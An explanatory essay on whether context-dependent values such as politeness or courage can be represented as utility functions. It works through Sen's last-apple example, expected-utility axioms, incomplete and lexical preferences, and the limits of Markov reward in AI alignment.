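# Can every context-dependent value be written as a utility function, and would it matter?

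## Thick values, utility functions and what is in dispute

A utility function assigns a number to every option or outcome, so that an observer can describe a person's choices as picking the available option with the highest number. Economists model consumers this way. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, also use utility functions, often calling them "reward functions", to represent what people want. Some philosophers and alignment researchers think utility functions represent many values badly. Courage, politeness and honesty mix description with evaluation, and how a person should act on them depends on the situation and on local custom. One reply is to add the situation as an input to the function. Critics answer that, with enough inputs, some utility function fits any behaviour, so finding one that fits politeness does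 not help anyone understand politeness.

### Thin and thick concepts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts calling an act "bad" with calling it "selfish". "Bad" is a thin concept, like "good", "better" and "preferred", because it evaluates with little descriptive content. Someone who calls an act bad condemns it but leaves nearly everything else about it open. "Selfish" is a thick concept, like "cruel", "courageous" and "polite", because it both describes and evaluates. Calling an act selfish usually condemns it too, but the word only applies if the agent put herself ahead of others to some marked degree.

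The label goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who seems to have adapted it in 1985 from "thick description". Gilbert Ryle had used that phrase for accounts of human activity that include people's purposes as well as their bodily movements, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had extended it to the meaning an act has within a culture. On Williams's account, whether a thick concept applies depends on the facts, and when it does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act. Many thick concepts also carry cultural information. "Chaste" has a role only within a certain sexual morality, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have two concepts of it.

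Philosophers have not agreed on a neutral definition beyond this. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who grants that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also grant that it is rude, so a neutral description can settle an evaluation. Her critics reply that the step from "overt sexual display" to "lewd" has the same form, yet a person can accept the description and refuse the condemnation. If they are right, two people could agree on all the neutral facts about a dinner and still disagree about whether anything bad had happened there. This matters for utility functions because anyone who wants to feed "the context" into one has to choose the terms in which to describe it, and Foot and her critics disagree about whether neutral terms are enough.

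According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers also hold that a thick concept, such as rudeness, can be negative in one context and positive in another. So context may affect both whether an act is rude and whether its rudeness counts against it.

### The guest and the last apple

A dinner guest sees two apples left in the bowl and takes one. On another evening, only one apple is left. The guest would enjoy it just as much but declines it because taking the last one is bad manners.

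The case comes from the economist Amartya Sen, and Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote his version at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. The guest appears to prefer an apple to nothing on one evening and nothing to an apple on the other, which breaks the standard consistency conditions that economists place on choice. Sen saw no inconsistency in the guest, and he thought the idea of detecting inconsistency from choices alone was confused. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that no one can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without bringing in something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In this case the guest is following a rule about last apples, and the choices no longer look inconsistent to an observer who knows the rule.

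This example helps define three terms. The menu is the set of options available in one choice, which on the second evening is the apple or nothing. The context is whatever in the situation may bear on the choice besides the option itself, including the menu, the company, the occasion and the customs of the house. A history is a whole sequence of states and actions, as opposed to a single state of the world. An evening on which the host pressed the last apple on a reluctant guest ends in the same state as an evening on which the guest grabbed it, with the bowl empty and the apple in the guest's hand. Only the histories differ, so we need the history to judge the guest's manners.

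Histories matter in machine learning for the same reason. The usual reward function scores one state and one action at a time and adds up the scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each state already includes the relevant past. A utility function over whole histories does not have this limit.

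### What the numbers stand for

On the reading most philosophers favour, to prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Many economists have used another reading, "revealed preference", on which a preference is just a disposition to choose. The two readings can differ widely, as they do in the guest's case. An observer using only revealed preference would record that the guest preferred no apple on the second evening.

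If there are finitely many options and the preferences rank them all without loops, anyone can assign the options numbers that rise with the ranking. These numbers show only the order. To measure how much better one option is than another, decision theorists use lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then setting Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1 makes Bangkok's 3/4.

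John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences allow this kind of measurement. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
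- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery *L* that yields outcome *O*ₖ with probability *p*ₖ, this is

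EU(*L*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ · *u*(*O*ₖ).

The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A result of this kind, called a representation theorem, shows that an observer can describe an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms as maximizing some quantity.

The theorem derives a utility function from preferences. It doesn't justify those preferences or limit what they are about, so a cruel person whose preferences satisfy the axioms has as valid a utility function as anyone else. One of the axioms, completeness, requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. That requirement is doubtful when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. On the revealed-preference reading, this doubt cannot arise, because a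 person who has to choose always chooses something.

Whether a single ranking fits the guest's choices on both evenings depends on the list of outcomes, which the theorem takes as given. No ranking fits both if the list contains just "an apple" and "no apple", but the conflict disappears if "the last apple" is a separate entry. The philosopher John Broome allows for such entries in defending transitivity. He argues that if the context of choice affects how the agent perceives an option, the description of the option should include it, and that otherwise the context makes no difference to the option. The reply that context can always go into the utility function applies this reasoning to every case.

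### Three ways to represent a value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" an extremely thin concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. A utility function that represents preferences is thin for the same reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people have preferences, but argue that people construct them from reasons and values, many of them thick, and that a model that starts with preferences leaves out those reasons and values.

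In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 87% used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly. They classed 66% as treating values thinly and 3% as treating them thickly, but these two figures deserve little weight because two annotators reading the same paper agreed on thin or thick only 52.8% of the time. The sample also favors preference-based work, since it consists of papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Smart and colleagues themselves find the prevalence of utility maximization unsurprising given how training on such preferences or feedback works. Their count is decent evidence that preference-based methods dominated one large and influential family of papers,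 but it does not show that those methods fail.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for an alternative in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper about aligning AI systems and the institutions around them together. Tan Zhi-Xuan is an author of both critiques, and Smart and colleagues name the earlier one as a starting point, so these sources are not independent. *Full-Stack Alignment* distinguishes three ways of representing what people value.

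Preferentist models use utility functions or preference orderings. Edelman and colleagues define them as models that constrain preferences only by mathematical properties such as transitivity and include no information about the preferences' origin, justification or social meaning. Their examples range from kidney-exchange markets to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. They object that people's choices reflect other influences as well as their values. For example, a person who puts career before relationships produces the same data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. An ordering also leaves out reasons. It can rank honesty above comfort without recording that honesty matters because of the trust it makes possible.

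They concede that preference models can "technically" handle social life through preferences about other people, strategies conditional on norms, or utility functions tied to roles. They also grant that reasons could be included if the model had an impractically large set of states, but add that some norm-driven decisions cannot be expressed as individual preferences at all. They usually criticize models in which an agent has a complete, context-independent ordering of outcomes. Making context an input removes the context-independence but does not answer their complaint that reasons are missing.

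Values-as-text is their name for writing values down in ordinary language and relying on a language model to interpret them. Their examples include Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, which both set out principles for a model's behaviour in prose. Text is flexible and anybody can edit it, but they object that a string of words does not specify what a value is. In their example, a model has been instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Helpfulness might mean supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers, and the word alone does not determine which. Values written as text can also be slogans. "Family Values" may express a considered view about child welfare or may just show which side someone is on. The exam case is hypothetical, and how consistently a capable model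 would handle it would have to be tested.

Edelman and colleagues instead propose thick models of value, which are structured representations that constrain what can count as a value or norm and record the reasons and social meaning behind it. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone should say. A thick model might admit only criteria that are part of living well and exclude mere means, such as acquiring wealth. It might require that an actual community accept a norm. Or it might record how one value improves on others, as when respect for the person one is talking to explains when honesty should give way to tact. One such method, moral graph elicitation, has been tried with the American public, but Edelman and colleagues describe the overall approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

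They want three things from any representation of values. The first is robustness against distortion. A good representation would distinguish a guest who declines the last apple out of politeness from one who is full, or who has been bullied into never taking anything. The second is better treatment of collective values and norms. The rule about last apples belongs to the whole table, so a model that represents it as one guest's distaste for last apples misdescribes it. The third is generalization, meaning guidance in situations nobody had in mind when the value was first put into words. A person who understands why the last apple is off limits has some idea what to do about the last slice of bread, or about a host who insists.

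### Three questions

People who argue about whether politeness "is" a utility function are often arguing about different questions, and the apple example is simple enough to distinguish them.

Whether the guest's value can be written as a utility function is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on which inputs the function may have. The strongest candidate is a context-conditioned utility, U(*x*, *c*), which scores an option *x* in a context *c*.

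A utility function can fit the guest's behavior and still tell us nothing about the guest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains the purchases by a greater liking for apples. Another assigns a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases, and it fits just as well. If a context-conditioned utility for politeness is of the second kind, its existence is no evidence that politeness involves maximizing.

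One question is whether writing a value as a utility function helps anyone learn it. A function might describe the guest correctly and still not help a newcomer, human or machine, who has to learn the manners of the house by watching. If the newcomer has seen twenty dinners, each with a bowl of apples, any number of functions U(*x*, *c*) will give the same answers about the apples but different answers about the bread.

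## How any contextual value can be written as a utility function

The dinner guest example has only three options, so we can check every step. The guest takes nothing when offered {apple 1, nothing}, but takes apple 1 when offered {apple 1, apple 2, nothing}.

Suppose that a function *u* gives each option one fixed number. The guest's first choice requires *u*(nothing) > *u*(apple 1), but the second requires *u*(apple 1) > *u*(nothing), so no fixed ranking of these three options fits the guest. Bossert and Suzumura list four standard consistency conditions that the guest breaks. One of them, condition α, comes from Sen's own earlier work and holds that anyone who chooses an option from a large menu should also choose it from a smaller menu that still contains it. The guest breaks this condition by taking apple 1 when apple 2 is also there and refusing it when apple 2 is gone.

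### Two repairs, and a third

One fix is to keep the three options as they are but give them a separate set of utilities for each menu *M*, so that the function becomes *U*(*x*, *M*). Another is to keep a single set of utilities but redescribe the options, as Broome allows, so that "the last apple" has its own utility.

| Repair | Bowl with one apple | Bowl with two apples |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indexed by menu | nothing = 1, apple 1 = 0 | apple 1 = 1, apple 2 = 0, nothing = 0 |
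| Options redescribed | nothing = 0, taking the last apple = −1 | taking an apple that is not the last = 1, nothing = 0 |

Both repairs work, but only redescription refers to a feature of the situation, whether an apple is the last one. The menu-indexed function is a pair of unconnected lists, which can't be used to predict what the guest would do with a bowl of three apples. Under the redescribed function, the guest takes one, because none of the three is the last. Redescription also gives apple 1 and apple 2 the same score, so the guest would be happy with either, which seems right for two identical apples.

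Naming the right feature takes some knowledge of manners. In 1996 the economists Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner formalized this kind of politeness as a rule of passing over the single best item and taking the next best. Bossert and Suzumura object that when a bowl holds one apple and one orange, the rule makes a guest who prefers apples take the orange, even though everyone else at the table may be hoping for it. "The last apple", "the last piece of fruit" and "the one piece I like best" all describe what the guest avoids on the two original evenings. But when the choice is between one apple and one orange, the guest may take the apple only if the rule is about the last piece of fruit.

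A menu can also affect a choice by giving the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home on learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. The tea is the same, but the invitee has learned something about the host. We can represent this by treating tea at a house where people take cocaine and tea at a house where they don't as separate outcomes. Suppose the first has a utility of −1, the second has a utility of 1, and staying at home has a utility of 0. If the invitee at first thinks the house is free of cocaine with probability 0.9, tea has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the invitee accepts. After the offer of cocaine, tea has an expected utility of −1, so the invitee stays at home. Ordinary expected utility covers this case because the menu has changed only the invitee's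 beliefs. In the apple example, the guest learns nothing new from the bowl, but the menu changes what taking an apple amounts to. The utility function therefore has to include either the menu or a description that depends on it.

Bossert and Suzumura defend the standard framework against Sen's criticism with a third repair. The guest still prefers an apple to nothing on both evenings, but a norm removes some options before the guest ranks the rest by preference. They write the norm as a list of menus paired with forbidden options. The guest's norm has one entry, which forbids apple 1 when the menu is {apple 1, nothing}. Sen had described a similar procedure in 1997, in which a person first restricts the menu to permissible options and then chooses the best of them. This approach represents the guest's appetite and manners separately, while redescription combines them into one score.

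Bossert and Suzumura also prove which patterns of choice fit a given norm. Suppose the norm forbids only taking the last apple, and a guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines when there are three. Declining implies that the guest finds taking nothing at least as good as taking any of the three apples, so taking nothing should also have been acceptable when there were two. It was not, so no preference combined with that norm fits this guest. This result depends on fixing the norm in advance. Bossert and Suzumura let a norm forbid almost anything, as long as it leaves something to choose. If we write the norm after watching the guest, we can forbid whatever the guest did not choose, so every guest fits.

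### A function for every pattern of choice

The same freedom makes a fully general construction possible. Let *C*(*M*, *c*) be the set of options that a person would choose from menu *M* in context *c*. It may contain several options, if any of them would do, but it is never empty. Define

*U*(*x*, *M*, *c*) = 1 if *x* is in *C*(*M*, *c*), and 0 otherwise.

The options on the menu with the highest score are then exactly the ones in *C*(*M*, *c*).

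Because *C*(*M*, *c*) is not empty, at least one option on the menu scores 1. No option scores higher, and by definition only the options in *C*(*M*, *c*) score 1, so they are exactly the highest-scoring options. The argument holds for every menu and context. Since the menu is part of the context, we can shorten the function to *U*(*x*, *c*).

The proof doesn't use transitivity, condition α or any other axiom of rational choice. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No fixed ranking fits those choices, but *U* does, because it assigns 1 to the fruit chosen from each pair. The construction works equally well for the polite guest and for a boor who takes an apple only when it is the last one. The proof assumes only that the person does something in every case, and even a refusal can count. In an example from Sen's 1997 paper, a reader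 who might well pick the government's newspaper from a full newsstand boycotts it once the government has outlawed all the others. If "no newspaper" counts as an option, *U* can score the boycott like any other choice. A similar construction works for whole histories, as with the shopper's ten apples and two oranges.

In its strongest form, the reply is that if there is a fact about what a courageous or tactful person would do in each context, there is a function *U*(*x*, *c*) that scores the courageous or tactful options highest. The fact that courage depends on context is no objection, because the function can vary with context in any way. To deny that courage can be written as a utility function, a critic would have to limit what may go into the function or deny that courage settles what to do in every context.

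### Reproducing choices and representing a ranking

The ones and zeros only distinguish the chosen options from the others within each context. We could replace them with 7 and 3 in one context and 100 and 99 in another without changing which options score highest. Declining the last apple and taking one of two apples both score 1, but this does not imply that the guest finds the two evenings equally good.

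The scores from the redescribed options look more informative, though the two evenings alone don't justify them either. Suppose the room is dark. The guest can feel one apple and thinks there is another in the bowl with probability *p*. With scores of −1 for taking the last apple and 1 for taking one that is not the last, the expected utility of taking the apple is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

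so the guest should take it if *p* is above 1/2. Now change the score for taking the last apple from −1 to −9. The guest's choices on the two original evenings remain the same, but the expected utility in the dark becomes 10*p* − 9, and the guest should reach for the apple only if *p* is above 0.9. The original choices show that taking the last apple is worse than taking nothing, but they give no hint of how much worse.

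Choices between gambles would settle it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern representation theorem needs its axioms because it uses one set of numbers to rank every gamble. Once the guest's choices between a few gambles have fixed the score for taking the last apple, the same score applies to every other gamble that involves it. The construction with ones and zeros can cover the dark room too, but only by treating each value of *p* as another context and recording what the guest does there.

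A representation theorem can have context as an input. In *Context and Decision*, O'Callaghan assumes that people can compare an action in one context with a different action in another context. His example is a planner who must decide in advance whether to evacuate or do nothing when a flood threatens. The context is the probability of a flood. She might prefer announcing an evacuation when the probability is 1/2 to doing nothing when it is 1/4.

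The standard theorem would require more of her, because she would have to rank every lottery over the four combinations of action and weather. One such lottery gives probability 1/2 to doing nothing with no flood, 1/4 to doing nothing with a flood, and 1/4 to evacuating with no flood. She evacuates a quarter of the time and a flood comes a quarter of the time, but the two never coincide. If her decision has no connection with the weather, they would coincide one time in sixteen, so none of her plans could produce this lottery. O'Callaghan avoids such comparisons by having her rank only pairs of an action and a context.

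His axioms resemble the standard ones. The planner's ranking of the pairs must be complete, transitive and continuous. Independence applies to each action separately: if she is indifferent between two contexts in which she takes the same action, she must remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with a third context. An action's utility in a mixture of contexts is then the weighted average of its utilities in those contexts. Some planners' utilities all share a single scale. For other planners, one action may be so clearly better than another in every context that only the order of their utilities is meaningful.

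A planner can violate these axioms. Suppose she is indifferent between evacuating at a 10% risk and at a 30% risk, but would rather evacuate at 30% than at 40%. Mixing each of the first two risks equally with a 50% risk gives 30% and 40%. Independence requires her to be indifferent between those too, so O'Callaghan's kind of function cannot represent her. The construction with ones and zeros still can, because it records only whether she evacuates at each level of risk. It doesn't compare levels of risk, since no menu offers her a choice between them. So a defender of the reply has a function that fits everyone, and theorems that make the numbers meaningful for people who satisfy certain axioms, but no function that fits everyone and has meaningful numbers.

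### Why the reply is attractive

The claim that any contextual value can be written as a utility function is more often conceded by critics of utility functions, such as Edelman and colleagues, than defended as a thesis. There are still good reasons to favor it.

Utility functions put different considerations on a common scale. We can think of the −1 for taking the last apple as the sum of 1 for enjoying an apple and −2 for being rude. If the guest has not eaten all day and the apple is worth 3, taking it scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the guest should take it. If being rude in front of the host's grandmother is worth −4, taking it scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the guest should go hungry. A norm that simply forbids taking the last apple doesn't allow these trade-offs unless someone writes the exceptions into it. The same scale also covers risk, as in the dark room.

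Another is that optimization methods need a number to maximize. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a common design for giving AI agents moral values. People judge simulated dilemmas, an algorithm infers reward or utility functions from their judgments, and a final step combines these into one reward function for the agent. Szabo and Modgil argue that the final step has to take context into account, and propose a way to do this.

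Szabo and Modgil's example is FROBO, an imaginary firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It has time to save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. Each action gets a score under each moral theory, and each theory has a weight, or credence, that reflects how many people support it. The usual method multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up and picks the action with the highest total. Szabo and Modgil adjust the weights for each action according to the context. If the robot lacks the computing power to predict whether the insulin will be needed, a theory that relies on such predictions gets less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin.

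Szabo and Modgil suggest that uncertainty, novelty and unforeseen alternatives should also affect the weights. Their case of an unforeseen alternative resembles the apple example. People may judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. They then learn that the tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil suggest that sacrificing the passenger is then no longer a duty, although neither of the original options has changed.

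Adjusting the weights can make the robot choose an option that scores lower on every theory, as a variant of the hospital case shows. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, gives the left-hand room 1 and the right-hand room 0. A two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere, gives them 4 and 3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the left-hand room totals 2.2 and the right-hand room 1.2. Now suppose the robot's computing power is so limited that three of these four scores get a reliability factor of 0.1, while the two-level theory's 3 for the right-hand room keeps a factor of 1 because it rests on a rule about saving lives. For the left-hand room, both weights shrink by the same proportion, so rescaling them to add up to 1 restores 0.6 and 0.4, and the total is still 2.2. For the right-hand room, the rescaled weights are about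 0.13 and 0.87, which raises the total to about 2.61, so the robot goes right.

This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too. The violation is possible only because the weights depend on context, so a theory can have different weights for the two rooms. Szabo and Modgil do not consider it a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it is a weak reason for sending the robot to the right. The two scores for the left-hand room are equally unreliable,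 and the rescaling cancels this out, so that room gets the same total as if the robot could calculate perfectly.

In any given context the method still gives each action one number, so FROBO maximizes a context-conditioned utility even while it violates the Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil nonetheless object to treating moral theories as mere utility functions or orderings, because this ignores how and why those theories support their verdicts. They add that such functions cannot properly represent deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and prohibitions.

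Some people defend utility functions as an account of what a person could coherently value after reflection, whatever the person actually chooses. A commenter in the forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* defends them this way, citing the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and arguments that people with inconsistent preferences can be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. The commenter argues that no AI system could perfectly satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so a utility function is a reasonable compromise, but later admits to not being fully convinced. Another participant asks which inconsistencies such a compromise should remove. He loves his children and likes chocolate, but is much more likely to want a break from his children than from chocolate, and he would want an AI system to give priority to the children. Reflection would never lead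 the polite guest to take the last apple, so a function that removed the difference between the two evenings would get the guest's values wrong. This defence therefore needs context as an input too.

It is also fair to ask critics who think a utility function leaves out part of politeness which part it leaves out, and why adding another input would not put it back. Another commenter in the discussion faces a similar difficulty. The commenter observes that every computer program behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function, and tries without success to work out what would make such a function "reasonable". Requiring it to be simple would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to be about states of the world would exclude them too, because people care about whole histories and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that a human could understand it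 also fails, since an AI system that extrapolated the values of octopuses might end up with something very alien.

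## The objection that a utility function loses or adds something

Some critics argue that a utility function leaves out specific features of how people value things. People sometimes cannot rank two options, sometimes put one value absolutely ahead of another, and often care how an outcome came about, not only what it is. If a single number cannot capture these things, the claim that any contextual value can be written as a utility function is false, or true only of the choices an observer records. A separate objection is that the function adds something, because its numbers imply comparisons between contexts even when the person never made them.

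### Options that a person cannot rank

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent such a gap if it assigns each option a single number, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

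Recording the gap as a tie can misrepresent the person's preferences, as what philosophers call the small-improvement argument shows. Suppose the person could also stay with a slightly higher wage, and prefers that to staying at the old wage. If staying at the old wage and moving were equally good, staying at the higher wage would have to be better than moving. But someone torn between freedom and security may be just as torn after a small raise, in which case the two original options were not equally good. In terms of utility, *u*(stay) = *u*(move) and *u*(stay with raise) > *u*(stay) together imply *u*(stay with raise) > *u*(move), a preference this person does not have. Adding context as an input doesn't help, because the person faces all three options in the same context.

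A defender can answer that one of the options is better for this person, who just doesn't know which. A small raise would not remove that doubt, so the person would hesitate just like someone with incomplete preferences. The small-improvement argument alone can't rule this out. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

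The defender can also claim only that the function represents the person's choices. The person will eventually stay or move, and the general construction assigns a 1 to whichever option they choose. But if they decided by tossing a coin, the 1 reflects how the coin landed, so the function matches the choice but misrepresents how the person values the two lives.

One repair uses a set of utility functions instead of a single one. For example, one function might give more weight to freedom and another to security.

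| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the old wage | 6 | 4 |
| Stay with a raise | 7 | 5 |
| Move | 3 | 8 |

The person prefers one option to another only if both functions give it the higher number. Both functions give the raise a higher number than the old wage, so the person prefers the raise. The functions rank moving and staying in opposite orders, with or without the raise, so the person has no preference between moving and staying in either case.

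Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list related repairs, such as giving each option a vector with one number per value, or an interval instead of a single number. Intervals can represent this example if an option counts as better only when its whole interval lies above the other's. Staying could get 4 to 5, staying with a raise 6 to 7, and moving 3 to 8. Suppose there is also a slightly improved version of moving. To beat the original, it needs an interval entirely above 8, but then it also beats both ways of staying, and the person may not think it does. No other choice of intervals avoids this problem, but the set of functions can, by giving the improved move 4 and 9.

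These repairs give up the single number that made utility functions convenient to maximize. An agent with a set of functions can reject an option when every function ranks some alternative higher, but it needs a further rule to choose among the remaining options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses the same limit in Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. The paper points out that anyone who accepts this hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incomparability.

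Another defence grants that people have gaps in their preferences but holds that rational people would not. Its main argument is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by their own standards. Someone who has no preference between moving and either wage might give up the raise in order to move, then give up moving for the old wage. They would end up with the old wage after turning down a higher one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Gustafsson (2022) with the most extensive version of this argument. They answer it with a point from Thornley (2023), that people are safe if they never accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. A person who gave up the raise would then refuse the old wage. Petersen (2023) formalized this into a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The rule makes choices depend on past choices, but it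 doesn't require anyone to fill in the missing ranking, so the money pump is weak evidence that a rational person must have a single utility function.

Filling in a ranking that a person has not made could do harm if an AI system then acted on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks careers or forms of society for people who have not done so, then steers them toward the highest-ranked option.

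### Absolute priorities

A person can also have a complete ranking that no utility function fits. Suppose someone always picks the more honest of two options, however uncomfortable, and considers comfort only when the options are equally honest. This is called a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second when the first letters match.

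In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used an ordering of this kind as an example of preferences that no real-valued function can represent. To prove this, let honesty *h* and comfort *k* each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that some function *u*(*h*, *k*) represents the ordering.

1. At each level of honesty, full comfort is better than none, so *u*(*h*, 1) > *u*(*h*, 0). These two numbers are the ends of an interval.
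2. The intervals for two different levels of honesty cannot overlap, because the least comfortable option at the higher level still beats the most comfortable option at the lower one.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each level of honesty has a fraction of its own.
4. We can put all the fractions in a numbered list, but there are too many levels of honesty between 0 and 1 for any such list. There are not enough fractions to go round, so *u* cannot exist.

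The proof works only if honesty varies continuously. If each option either involves a lie or does not, we can add 100 to the comfort score of every option without a lie, and the totals will put all the options in the right order.

The difficulty returns when choices involve risk, because the probability of lying can take any value from 0 to 1. Someone who puts honesty absolutely first will always choose the lower probability. Under the function just described, an option with no risk of lying and no comfort scores 100. An option with a 0.5% risk of lying and a comfort score of 0.6 has an expected utility of 0.995 × 100 + 0.6 = 100.1, so a maximizer would accept the risk. If we replace 100 with a million, the maximizer will still accept a smaller risk. Lexical priorities violate the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so expected utility can't represent them, whatever numbers we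 choose.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone has such priorities. Most people who say that honesty comes first would probably accept a one-in-a-billion chance of telling a lie to spare a friend a year of pain. They give honesty a very large weight, which a utility function can represent. For someone who does put honesty absolutely first, a designer can keep separate scores for honesty and comfort and compare them in that order, one of the methods Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention for combining several values. The general construction also reproduces this person's choices from any finite menu, because it scores each menu separately and doesn't have to fit every option into one ranking.

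### Promises and the past

Promises are hard to express in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, because the usual reward function only adds up scores for single steps. For a history *ξ* with states *s*ₜ and actions *a*ₜ, the total is

*U*(*ξ*) = Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Researchers call a reward function "Markov" if it depends only on the current step. Suppose two guests are at the door at the end of an evening, with dirty dishes in the sink, and one of them promised to wash up. If the state includes only the dishes and the guest's position, a Markov reward function gives both guests the same reward for going home.

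Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies (rules that give an action for every state), a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories. For each definition, they proved that there is some task in some environment that no Markov reward function captures. One such task is to always move in the same direction across a grid. Any of the four directions will do, but if the state is just the agent's position, no reward function makes those four policies better than all the others.

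A smaller example from the same paper shows why. The agent visits two states and has to take each of two actions in exactly one of them. As an etiquette version, suppose a guest will attend two dinners and should give a toast at exactly one. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the rewards for giving a toast at the first and second dinner, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ the rewards for staying quiet.

| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
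|---|---|---|
| Toast at the first dinner only | *t*₁ + *q*₂ | Yes |
| Toast at the second dinner only | *q*₁ + *t*₂ | Yes |
| Toast at both | *t*₁ + *t*₂ | No |
| Toast at neither | *q*₁ + *q*₂ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *q*₁ + *q*₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no rewards can make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones. But if the state at the second dinner includes whether the guest has already given a toast, the reward function can solve this by giving 1 at that dinner for a toast if there was none before, 1 for staying quiet if there was one, and 0 otherwise.

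Enlarging the state works for any utility function over finite histories. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history, and the reward function gives 0 at every step until the last, when it gives the history's utility. For the guest at the door, the state needs only one extra entry to record the promise.

Rewards based on whole histories have to cover a very large number of cases. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are already 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of actions. Abel and colleagues doubted for this reason that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest reward machines as an alternative. These are a compromise, since they track a few relevant facts about the past and base the reward on those.

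One of the tasks remains inexpressible even after this repair. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches earn the same rewards, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Some thick concepts seem to depend on this kind of difference. A person who never meets danger may still be brave or cowardly, but the rewards from their actual life would be the same either way. A context-conditioned utility handles this better than a sum of rewards because it can score what the person would do in each context, including those that never arise.

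Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They generated small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. In nearly all cases, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that the failures are not confined to contrived examples, but it does not estimate how many human values a designer would be unable to express with Markov rewards, because the sets of policies were random.

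Their result about several environments is more relevant to context-dependent values. A task may be expressible in each environment even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore have no suitable reward function.

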